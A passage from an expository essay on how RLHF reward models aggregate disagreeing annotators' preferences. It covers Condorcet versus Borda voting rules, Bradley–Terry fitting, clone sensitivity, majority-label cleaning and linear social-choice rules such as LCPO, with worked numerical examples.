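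Together, the two cancellations reverse the majority in the assisted-dying example, where A is again the direct answer, B the balanced one and C the refusal. Of 100 annotators, 51 rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. We can add 49 imaginary annotators who rank C, A, B and 49 who rank B, A, C. These rankings are opposites, so by Saari's reasoning adding them changes nothing. But the electorate now contains 49 complete cycles, and removing them leaves 2 annotators who rank A, B, C and 49 who rank B, A, C. The annotators who put A first have gone from a majority of 51 to 49 to a minority of 2 to 49. Someone who finds the cancellation attractive in Condorcet's example, where no candidate has a majority of first places, may find it much less attractive here.

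Risse concludes that neither side can give the other a reason to switch. His own method picks the ranking with the most support in pairwise votes, whereas Borda's rule compares the support for each option, and each maximises something worth having. On his view, some losers would therefore have won under an equally reasonable rule. He seems right about the general dispute, but a developer may have a reason to prefer one rule. If it cannot justify its list of candidate responses, it should worry more about Borda's dependence on that list than about whether cyclic groups cancel.

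### Two groups that agree

If two groups of annotators each choose B, the combined group should presumably choose B too. Borda's rule guarantees this because it adds the two groups' points together. In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick showed that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee it, unless the rule may choose at random.

Consider Black's procedure, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda's rule. Eleven annotators work in two groups.

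| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In group 1, A beats B by 5 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. There is no Condorcet winner, so the procedure uses Borda's rule, and B wins with 9 points against 8 for A and 7 for C. In group 2, B is the Condorcet winner. But when all eleven vote together, A beats both B and C by 6 to 5, so the procedure elects A.

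Changing the procedure's second step would not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof with nine voters. Six of them form two complete cycles, and a rule must choose at least one winner among them, possibly in a tie. Suppose B is one of the winners. The other three voters rank A, B, C once and B, A, C twice, so B is their Condorcet winner. Since both groups accept B, and the second accepts nobody else, B should be the sole winner among all nine. But A beats each of the others by 5 to 4, so A is the Condorcet winner. If the rule chooses A or C in the first group instead, relabeling the options in the second group produces the same contradiction. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) reports that no smaller electorate produces the conflict with three options.

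The winner changes from B to A because group 2 unanimously prefers A to C. Most of group 1 already preferred A to B, but A lost to C there. Group 2's votes reverse that loss and break the cycle, and A still beats B. The conflict cannot arise when each group has the same Condorcet winner, because two majorities for an option against the same rival always add up to a majority. It requires at least one group to have no Condorcet winner. If that is rare in annotation data, the problem is minor. Even if it is common, a developer who pools everyone's comparisons before training never has to reconcile separate group decisions. The problem would be more serious for a company that announced the results of consultations in several countries and then trained on the combined data, since it might have to explain why a response that won in every country lost overall.

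*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes splitting evaluators at random into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both, and using the rule whose two results differ least. One motivation is that a model should not depend too much on which evaluators a developer happened to recruit. Condorcet's criterion does worse than Borda's rule by this standard in his own example. If a developer drew 1,001 annotators at random from a large population whose rankings had the same proportions as those of the 81 voters, A would beat B in about 65 per cent of such samples, whereas B would have more Borda points than A in over 99 per cent. A's majority over B is only one vote in 81, while Borda's rule also uses the much larger difference in where people rank C.

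As with two responses, this is a reason to treat a very narrow majority in a sample as a tie. It does not count against the criterion for the whole population. It also does not show that B is the right choice, since a rule can give the same unsatisfactory answer every time.

### A voter who does better by staying away

The same eleven annotators illustrate another drawback. If one of the two who rank B, A, C takes part, A wins. If she stays away, A still beats B by 6 to 4 but ties with C at 5 to 5, so A is no longer the Condorcet winner. Black's procedure then uses Borda's rule, which gives B 12 points, A 11 and C 7, so her first choice, B, wins because she didn't vote.

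This is a no-show paradox, in which a voter would do better by not voting. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, every Condorcet-consistent rule produces this paradox in some elections. Borda's rule never does, because a voter who ranks B above A always adds more points to B than to A, so her vote cannot turn a victory for B into one for A.

In politics the paradox is troubling partly because citizens decide whether to vote. An annotator usually decides whether to work based on the pay, and she does not know how the others will rank the responses, so she is unlikely to stay away to influence the model. But the paradox could still frustrate a developer's intentions when it chooses whom to recruit. Suppose it finds that it has too few older annotators and hires one more, who ranks B first. Adding her ranking could make the model favour A.

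As with two groups that agree, the paradox requires that the electorate lack a Condorcet winner either before or after the voter joins. Her vote cannot replace one Condorcet winner with another that she likes less, because it widens the first option's lead over the second. The failure should count for little where cycles and ties are rare, and for more where a developer compares many responses with similar levels of support.

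### Voters who misreport their rankings

The last drawback concerns whether voters report their rankings honestly. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, studies rules that combine voters' rankings into a single ranking. He measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs of candidates that they order differently, and assumes that each voter wants the result to be as close as possible to her own ranking. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to her true ranking by reporting a false one.

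Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule satisfies what he calls majority-consistency when there are at least four options and at least nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. He uses the term for pairwise majority consistency (PMC) in a setting where the rule can output any ranking, not for majority consistency as defined earlier. The exceptions come from the method of proof. With exactly four options, a computer search extends the result to any number of voters from three up.

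He gives an example with five voters and Kemeny's rule. Their rankings of options a, b, c and d are:

- a, b, c, d
- c, d, a, b
- d, b, a, c
- b, c, d, a
- a, d, c, b

Kemeny's rule returns d, a, b, c, which differs from the fourth voter's ranking on four of the six pairs. If she swaps her first two options and reports c, b, d, a, the rule returns c, d, a, b. This differs from her true ranking on only three pairs, so the false report helps her.

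The general proof uses two electorates of nine voters that differ in one person's ballot. The majority preferences form a cycle in both, so PMC does not directly fix the output in either. But changing one ballot can remove the cycle, and PMC fixes the output in the resulting electorates. If no voter may gain by changing their ballot, those fixed outputs leave only one possible ranking for each of the two original electorates. The voter whose ballot differs between them then prefers the ranking produced by lying.

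Suppose there are no ties and the majority verdicts form a ranking both when a voter is honest and when she lies. Under PMC she cannot gain from the lie, because a false vote on any pair can only move the majority away from her true opinion. So without ties, a voter can gain by lying only if the majority verdicts contain a cycle when she is honest or when she lies.

The theorem should count for very little in the comparison with Borda's rule, because nearly all other rules are open to manipulation as well. Lederer also proves that no strategyproof rule can treat voters alike and respect unanimous preferences if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. He measures how much a voter can gain by counting the pairs on which the result agrees with her true preferences, and dividing the count when she lies by the count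 when she is honest. With ten options, the largest possible ratio under Kemeny's rule is between 35 and 45. Under Borda's rule the ratio has no upper limit, because an honest voter may agree with the result on no pair and still be able to improve it by lying.

In Condorcet's election, nine of the 30 voters who rank A, B, C could make A win under Borda's rule by reporting A, C, B. B's total would fall from 109 to 100, one point below A's. Under Black's procedure, B's supporters could try something similar by moving A below C, but 20 of the 29 voters who rank B, A, C would need to do it. C would then beat A, creating a cycle, and B would win under Borda's rule, which Black's procedure uses when there is a cycle.

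## The standard reward model, which follows Borda's rule

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to annotators' comparisons has chosen Borda's rule over Condorcet's, usually without knowing it. With unlimited data, and if the model can assign any reward to any response, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores. In the assisted-dying example, it gives the highest reward to B, the balanced answer, although 51 per cent of annotators put A, the direct answer, first.

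### From the loss function to Borda scores

Fitting a reward model means minimising its loss, a number that measures how badly the rewards predict the annotators' choices. Take two responses, y and z. Let P be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let d be the reward gap r(y) − r(z). The Bradley–Terry model predicts the share σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), and the pair adds this amount to the loss:

−P · ln σ(d) − (1 − P) · ln(1 − σ(d))

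The derivative of this expression with respect to r(y) is σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the actual one. If all pairs count equally, the derivative of the whole loss with respect to r(y) is the sum of these differences over all the other responses. It must be zero at the minimum, so for every response y:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

Both sums run over every response z other than y. The right-hand side is y's Borda score (with 100 annotators, its Borda points divided by 100). The best fit therefore matches each response's total but can get individual pairs wrong.

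A response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides for y's comparison with itself makes the sums cover the same list for every response. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) is the same function for all responses. Every term of f increases with t, so f(r(y)) can be higher only if r(y) is higher.

In the example, if we fix A's reward at 0, B gets about 0.71 and C, the refusal, gets about −0.80. The next table compares the shares these rewards predict with the actual shares.

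| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 51% | 33% |
| A with C | 51% | 69% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

A's two shares add up to 102 per cent in both columns, so they satisfy the equation. But the fitted rewards predict that two-thirds of annotators prefer B to A, although a majority actually prefers A. If the model initially gave the three responses equally often and β is 5, the trained policy gives B about 97 per cent of the time.

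Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied the ranking of chess players in the 1920s, and report that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it independently. These earlier researchers assumed that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, the response with the higher reward wins the majority contest and also has the higher average, so Condorcet and Borda agree. Anderson and colleagues stated the Borda result in a more general form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved it for RLHF with annotators who disagree. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and rewards that can be set independently for each response. They also add a small penalty for large rewards to guarantee that a best fit exists. Real reward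 models score all responses with the same parameters, so they may follow Borda's rule only roughly.

### When the sample of responses decides the winner

Because Borda's rule depends on the list of options, so does the reward model. Adding near-copies of the refusal increases B's lead.

| Refusals among the responses | B's reward minus A's | Predicted share who prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 49% |
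| 1 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.08 | 89% |
| 20 | 3.56 | 97% |

The actual share who prefer B to A is 49 per cent in every row. Each extra refusal gives B another unanimous victory and A another victory by 51 to 49.

Developers usually sample the responses from a language model. If both responses in each pair are random draws, B gets a higher reward than A once refusals make up more than 2 per cent of the draws. B's win rate is 49 percentage points higher than A's against a refusal and one point lower against anything else, so B leads when 0.49w is greater than 0.01(1 − w), where w is the proportion of refusals. With one response of each kind, A would instead get the higher reward if annotators compared it with B more than about 25 times as often as they compared either with C.

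The model would give the balanced answer partly because an earlier version sometimes refused. That is a poor reason to side with the smaller group over the 51 per cent, because it has nothing to do with how many people want each answer or how much it would benefit them. A change to the sampling settings, or a filter that removes refusals, could reverse the result without anyone noticing. Someone who could add responses to the dataset could also reverse it on purpose.

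The dependence on sampling may be defensible if the sampled responses are what users would otherwise receive. A high Borda score then means that people would usually prefer this response to the one they would have got, which is a sensible reason to make it more common. But training changes what users receive. B's lead comes from the old model's refusals, and B keeps its reward after training has made refusals rare.

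Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change any of the rewards. They prove that the standard method fails this test even for an exact copy. In their example, three groups containing 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the annotators disagree about three responses. The first response leads the second by 1.59 to 1.50 in Borda score, but when a copy of the third response is added, the second leads the first by 2.14 to 2.04.

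The proposed remedy is a weighted loss, which treats responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. For instance, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added, the two together have a weight of 0.42, so the copy takes most of its weight from the original. The fitted rewards then follow a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight.

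If A, B and C start with equal weights, 20 near-copies of the refusal will together have roughly the weight of one. This gives the second row of the table again, where B still leads. The method therefore removes the effect of duplicating the refusal but not the effect of including it, and it doesn't make the reward model Condorcet-consistent.

It also requires the developer to decide which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues point out that this decision replaces the task of finding the duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues measure the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Their guarantee assumes that annotators value nearby responses similarly. An embedding that put "this should be legal" close to "this should not be legal" would be a bad choice, because the method would treat opposite answers as near-copies.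 The developer must also decide how far the space of possible responses extends. In the example, A leads if the region closest to a refusal makes up less than 2 per cent of that space, and B leads if it makes up more.

Procaccia and colleagues compared the two methods on a request to describe Paris. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of annotator with different interests. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward. When the researchers added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions, art came first, although they had instructed 70 per cent of the simulated annotators to prefer romance to art. The weighted method ranked romance first in both cases. The researchers added the near-copies deliberately and draw no conclusion about how common such copies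 are in real data.

### Broadly acceptable or merely bland

B may still be the better response to train towards. All the annotators rank it first or second, whereas 49 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring responses that most people find acceptable over those with deeper but narrower support. This is attractive for a company that has to give millions of people one answer on assisted dying.

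A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the rule treats divisive options. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 has a value equal to its number in every comparison. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number in half of the comparisons and zero in the other half. The average value rises all the way to 1, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it, because a divisive option loses half of its comparisons with even the worst of the other options. The rewards the researchers' model learned closely followed the Borda scores.

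Critics of Borda's rule complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Suppose a user wants an opening line for a wedding speech, and the model produces a dry joke, a crude joke, a polite remark and a clumsier version of the polite remark. Of 100 annotators, 51 rank the dry joke first, followed by the polite remark, its clumsier version and the crude joke. The other 49 rank the crude joke first and the dry joke last, with the polite remark and then its clumsier version in between. Nobody ranks the polite remark first, but it wins with 200 points, against 153 for the dry joke and 147 for the crude one.

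Without the clumsy version, the dry joke would win by 102 points to 100. The polite remark wins only because the list includes a worse remark of the same kind, and a model that writes many dull responses will produce many of these. The case for Borda's rule is therefore strongest when the developer has chosen the list of responses carefully and people want a compromise on the prompt. They may want one on a political question, but probably not on a request for a joke. A developer who fits one reward model to all prompts applies Borda's rule to both.

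A broadly acceptable response can also fail some users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information lower, so the chatbot gives it less often, although low-income students may depend on it.

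Annotators can manipulate Borda's rule even if they only compare pairs. An annotator who wants A to win and has to compare B with C can choose C, even though she thinks B is better. In the assisted-dying example, 48 of the 51 annotators who favour A would have to do this for A to receive the highest reward, so they would probably need to coordinate.

### Cleaning the data with majority labels

When developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair to remove noise, the share P in the loss becomes 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. The rest of the derivation is the same, but the right-hand side of the equation now counts the contests that y wins. This count is y's Copeland score, so A gets the highest reward.

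Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They also show that fitting to majority labels satisfies majority consistency, Condorcet consistency, PMC and Pareto optimality when rewards are unrestricted and every annotator gives a complete ranking. In their proof, they overlook that the fitting would increase a Condorcet winner's reward without limit, because the equation requires a predicted share of exactly 1 for each contest the winner wins and no finite reward gap produces that share. Adding the penalty for large rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues use solves this problem without changing the Copeland ranking.

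A routine step in preparing the data therefore replaces one voting rule with another and changes the winner. It also discards the size of each majority. With the penalty, A's reward exceeds B's by the same amount as B's exceeds C's, although only 51 per cent prefer A to B and everyone prefers B to C. But near-copies of the refusal can no longer put B ahead, because A beats every one of them.

All this assumes that the majority label matches the population's majority. If 51 per cent of the population favours A, most of a panel of three randomly chosen annotators will prefer A to B only 51.5 per cent of the time. If the same choice comes up on many similar prompts, with a new panel each time, a reward model that treats these prompts alike will follow Borda's rule applied to the panels' verdicts. B will still win unless the panels choose A more than two-thirds of the time, which would take around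 460 annotators per panel. If 60 per cent of the population ranked A, B, C and 40 per cent ranked B, C, A, panels of five would be enough, because they would choose A about 68 per cent of the time. Majority labels from small panels therefore change the result only when the population's majority is fairly large.

### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF, without the extra step, satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency on much of the data that developers collect. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite its known violations of these requirements.

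The result depends on the assumption that exactly one annotator compares each pair of distinct responses. Different pairs can go to different annotators, and the recorded choices can form a cycle, even if one person makes them all. Later papers describe the assumption as one annotator per comparison, which omits the requirement that every pair be compared. Under the assumption, each recorded share is either 1 or 0. Borda and Copeland scores are then the same, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward.

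The "majority" in this theorem is thus the choice of a single annotator, and the Condorcet winner of the recorded data may not be the Condorcet winner of the population. Suppose a different, randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs in the assisted-dying example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 per cent. B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons if it beats A, which has a probability of 49 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent of cases, the choices form a cycle. The reward model ranks the winner of the recorded comparisons first, but that winner is B nearly twice as often as A.

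If the same annotator judges all three pairs for a prompt, her favourite wins, so the winner is A with probability 51 per cent and B with probability 49 per cent, as under lottery voting. But over many similar prompts, a reward model that gives similar prompts similar rewards cannot fit each annotator's preferences separately. A wins an average of 1.02 comparisons per prompt and B wins 1.49, which are their original Borda scores, so the model again favours B.

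The assumption is realistic for some datasets. Xiao and colleagues point out that a second annotator for every comparison would roughly double the cost. They also cite OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, for which each annotator ranked four to nine responses per prompt. One annotator's ranking covers every pair, so the assumption holds if nobody else ranks the same responses. It also holds when one annotator compares the only two responses to a prompt, but Condorcet and Borda always agree when there are only two. It fails when several annotators judge the same pair, or when they compare only some of the pairs. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and a developer who samples a new pair for each annotator will leave most pairs uncompared.

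The theorem therefore applies to much real data, but it is a weak explanation of RLHF's success because it guarantees agreement only with whichever annotator happened to judge each pair. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labels. A developer who pays for more annotators per pair and fits the reward model to all their votes loses the guarantee, even though the data are then better evidence of what the majority wants.

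## Linear reward functions: what majority consistency costs

The link between Bradley–Terry and Borda's rule holds when training can set each reward independently. Ge and colleagues, who brought pairwise majority consistency (PMC) into the study of AI alignment, consider reward models that must compute every reward from features of the text, which can make some rankings impossible. They prove that the standard fit can violate both PMC and Pareto optimality.

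### Rewards computed from features

Ge and colleagues call their model linear social choice. Each response has d numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(c) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Training chooses the weights θ, while the features stay fixed. This is roughly what happens when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model and freezes the rest of the network, which turns text into numbers. Ge and colleagues also assume that each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, with her own weights.

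With one feature, only two rankings are possible. Suppose the developer scores the three responses about assisted dying for directness, giving 2 to A (the direct answer), 1 to B (the balanced one) and 0 to C (the refusal). The developer could instead score them for even-handedness, giving 2 to B, 1 to C and 0 to A. The next table shows which ranking a Bradley–Terry fit produces in each case when 51 per cent of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A.

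| Features | Rankings the reward can express | Ranking the fit selects |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | A, B, C and C, B, A | A, B, C |
| Even-handedness | B, C, A and A, C, B | B, C, A |
| Both | all six | B, A, C |

If directness is the only feature, the Condorcet winner, A, comes first, but only because the reward function cannot produce Borda's ranking. If even-handedness is the only feature, A comes last, although 51 per cent of annotators put it first. The choice of features can therefore decide the result before anyone chooses a voting rule.

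A linear reward function with two features can produce every ranking of three responses unless the responses lie on a line in feature space. More generally, d features can produce every ranking of d + 1 responses in general position, but with more responses some rankings become impossible. With two features, as the weight vector turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when two responses tie, which happens twice for each pair. Four responses can therefore appear in at most 12 of their 24 possible orders, and six responses in at most 30 of 720.

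### Overruling every annotator

Ge and colleagues use six responses with two features each to show what can go wrong. Three of them, a, b and c, are far apart, and each has a near-copy, a′, b′ and c′. In the version below, two of the three annotators weight the features by (1, 3), and the third by (−1, 0). The last column gives the rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit to all three annotators' comparisons of every pair.

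| Response | Features | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer c′ to c, but c gets the higher reward, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates PMC, because the weights (1, 3) produce the majority's ranking but the fit returns a different one.

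This happens because the large differences between a, b and c determine the weights. The majority wins each of those contests by two to one, and the rewards that best fit these results are evenly spaced. The first feature is also evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so the fitted reward depends almost entirely on it. c′ is slightly worse than c on the first feature but makes up for this on the second, which the majority values highly but the fitted reward gives almost no weight. Correcting the order of c′ and c would require a large change in the weights, and the loss from misordering such a close pair is small.

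In the general construction, c′ has the features (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is less than 1. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Ge and colleagues state that the weights (1, 1) produce the majority's ranking, but these weights give c′ a value of −(1 − δ)ε, which is below c's value of 0. Weights of (1, t) produce the majority's ranking when t is greater than 1/δ. Nasipuri and colleagues also report that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that the theorem holds once this is corrected.

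The proof begins with ε = 0, where each copy coincides with its original. The loss is then four times the loss for a, b and c alone, plus a constant, so the best weights are the same as for those three responses. These weights would rank c above c′ if c′ moved slightly in the chosen direction. Since the best weights change only slightly when ε does, a small enough ε produces the violation. The argument covers any convex loss that falls below its value at zero somewhere, provided that the loss is strictly convex or never decreases as the reward gap in the wrong direction grows. The size of the majority may have to depend on the loss, but any majority works with Bradley–Terry.

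The theorem shows that violations can happen, but not that they are common or large. In this example, c leads c′ by only 0.04, which would raise its odds against c′ by about 4 per cent if β is 1. The majority's favourite, a, still comes first, so the example violates neither majority consistency nor the Condorcet criterion. The assisted-dying example with both features violates both criteria, although it respects unanimity.

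### Why majority verdicts are not enough

Ge and colleagues prove that a developer can secure PMC by fitting the linear reward to majority verdicts, as in the unrestricted case. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, multiplying them all by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as the developer likes. Any other ranking gets at least one verdict wrong, which under Bradley–Terry adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss.

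But this fix gives up the guarantee of unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can rank one response above another that all annotators prefer to it. Their example has five annotators, four features and nine responses. Four responses, P1 to P4, each have a value of 1 on one feature and 0 on the others. Four more have −1 in place of 1. The ninth, M, has a value of 1/5 on every feature.

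Each of the five annotators ranks one of P1 to P4 first and M second, followed by the other three and then the four opposites. At most two annotators rank any given response above M, so M beats every other response by majority. But no linear reward can rank M first. If w is the largest absolute value among the weights, M's reward is at most 4w/5, while either the response with only that weight's feature or its opposite gets w.

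The rule must therefore put something above M, and the majority verdicts aren't enough to determine which choice is safe. Ge and colleagues give four sets of ballots that produce the same majority verdict on every pair. In one set, P1 gets no first places, so all five annotators prefer M to P1. In the other three, the same is true of P2, P3 and P4 respectively. Whichever of these four a rule puts above M, it overrules all five annotators in one of the sets. Putting one of the opposites above M overrules them in every set.

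If rewards were unrestricted, the Copeland rule would put M first, and the conflict would disappear. Majority consistency and unanimity are compatible in principle, but they conflict here because the reward model can't represent the majority's ranking and the rule has discarded the information needed to choose a good substitute.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues restore that information in a rule they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, or LCPO. It works as follows:

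1. Record the majority verdict on each pair of responses, and note which verdicts are unanimous.
2. Count how many contests each response wins, which is its Copeland score.
3. Consider only weights that respect every unanimous verdict.
4. Find the response with the highest Copeland score that some of these weights can rank first, and put it first.
5. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end of the list.

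A response can take a given place if some set of weights scores each required winner at least one point above the loser. Testing this means solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The number of programs grows at most with the square of the number of responses.

In the example with nine responses, M has the highest Copeland score but cannot come first, and P1 and P2 tie for the next highest. If nobody ranks one of these two first, the unanimous preference for M rules that one out, and LCPO puts the other first and M second. In the example with six responses, LCPO returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

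LCPO satisfies Pareto optimality, PMC and majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, under which a winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up her ranking. LCPO ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever a linear reward can do so without contradicting a preference that all annotators share. However, if LCPO returns the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators, it may return a different one for the combined group. In the linear setting, Kemeny's rule avoids this problem but can violate Pareto optimality.

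These guarantees depend on the assumption that the features can express each annotator's ranking. If they can, any single annotator's weights will agree with every unanimous preference. A majority's favourite can also come first, because the people who chose it rank it first. The assumption fails if the developer describes the three assisted-dying responses only by even-handedness. All annotators prefer B to C, so LCPO must rank B, C, A, which puts A last even though it is the favourite of 51 per cent.

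LCPO needs only the majority and unanimous verdicts, not complete rankings, and a developer could estimate these from a sample. But a sample can misjudge unanimity. If 1 per cent of the population prefers c to c′, a panel of five will still unanimously prefer c′ about 95 per cent of the time. In a panel of a thousand, one careless annotator can break unanimity and remove the constraint it imposes. With only one annotator per pair, every verdict counts as unanimous, so if the verdicts form a cycle, no weights satisfy them all and LCPO returns nothing.

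### Larger reward models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that using a more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem illustrated by the six-response example. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, as the voters. This makes violations of unanimity more worrying, because two or three principles will often agree completely, while a large group of annotators rarely will. A violation means that one response can be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

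Even when the voters are linear, a reward that is a polynomial in the features can violate unanimity. For any fixed degree d, there is a set of d(d + 1) + 2 responses for which the fitted polynomial does so, so eight responses are enough for degree 2. In this construction, two principles disagree about every pair except one, and the principle that values the first feature has the majority of the votes. Among nearly all the responses, each gain on the first feature comes with a larger loss on the second, so responses with more of the first feature have a lower total. The fit gives these responses higher rewards, and the learned reward is close to minus the sum of the two features. As a result, when one response is slightly better than its neighbour on both features, it gets a lower reward even though both principles prefer it.

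Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar failure of unanimity for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, of any fixed width of at least two, and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the architecture of current language models. They prove that for each model size, some dataset causes a violation. For a given dataset, a large enough model may still fit every reward freely, and the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity when all pairs count equally. It is not yet known how often real datasets resemble the constructed ones.

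Changing the data helps more. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward fitted with any of a wide range of losses respects unanimity, as long as at least two voters have different priorities. If the lengths vary with direction, the guarantee can fail. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* claimed more broadly that uniform coverage recovers the axiomatic guarantees, but the revised paper adds the condition on length and proves that PMC still fails.

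For Bradley–Terry, there is a short explanation. If z is the reward gap in favour of the response a voter prefers, the loss can be split into two parts:

ln(1 + e^−z) = −z/2 + ln(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2))

The logarithm on the right is the same for z and −z, so with evenly spread comparisons it depends on the size of the weights but not on their direction. The term −z/2 therefore determines the direction, and the weights point in the same direction as the average of the voters' weight vectors after each is scaled to the same length. If every voter likes a change, this average reward increases too, so it respects unanimity, but it may disagree with the majority when voters are divided.

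Suppose 51 per cent of annotators care only about directness and 49 per cent only about even-handedness. The fitted reward weights the two features 51 to 49. PMC requires the reward to ignore even-handedness, because a majority prefers any gain in directness, however small, to any gain in even-handedness. If two annotators in a hundred switched from directness to even-handedness, PMC would require the reward to ignore directness instead. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this requirement is desirable, since in many applications people may prefer something in between. Their objection is strong where the same weights apply to thousands of prompts, because the majority could then give up a little directness on some prompts to give the minority large gains on others, and PMC forbids any such exchange.

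Covering all directions evenly would be hard in practice. A developer can easily scale all the differences to the same length, but a text embedding often has hundreds of dimensions, and a language model's responses won't be spread evenly across them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions and, if necessary, collecting more. They haven't shown how much data this would take, and they leave open whether evenness in an embedding means anything that would justify the change.

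### The smallest departure from a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how much a linear reward must bend to satisfy the requirements. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each response:

r(c) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + ε_c

A linear program then finds the weights and corrections that minimise the total size of the corrections. Each required winner must lead the loser by at least a margin η, and each weight must stay between −1 and 1. The required winners come from the procedures described earlier, which either enforce every majority verdict or discard only enough verdicts to break the cycles.

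The majority ranks the assisted-dying responses A, B, C. If even-handedness is the only feature and the margin is 0.1, the program gives even-handedness a weight of −0.05 and lowers the reward of C, the refusal, by a further 0.15. The rewards are then 0 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.2 for C, which matches the majority's ranking with the required margin.

For m responses, the total correction is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, which is 0.2 in this example. This is because one can always ignore the features, by setting their weights to zero, and space the rewards η apart. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need at least half that amount, so no bound can grow more slowly than the square of m. With a margin of 1/m², the total is at most a quarter, whatever the annotators prefer. This is only limited reassurance, because the corrections shrink with the margin even when the features are useless.

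A more serious difficulty is that the corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a new response gets its reward from the weights alone. In the example, the weights alone rank the responses A, C, B, which reverses everyone's preference for B over C. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a further program that also adds a penalty, scaled by an adjustable factor λ, for each required margin that the weights alone do not reach. As λ increases, the bound on the corrections rises and then levels off at (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a required pair.

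The penalty doesn't help in the example. The order A, C, B breaks one verdict and the only alternative, B, C, A, breaks two, so the program still chooses A, C, B for any λ. It does so even though the verdict this order breaks is unanimous and the two it keeps have majorities of 51 per cent. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which takes account of margins, chooses B, C, A.

Nasipuri and colleagues found the same difference in experiments on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements, represented each statement and its question together as 768 features, and repeated the test with fewer features. The table gives the share of verdicts that the weights alone reverse, for linear Bradley–Terry ("BT") and for the program with the penalty ("LP").

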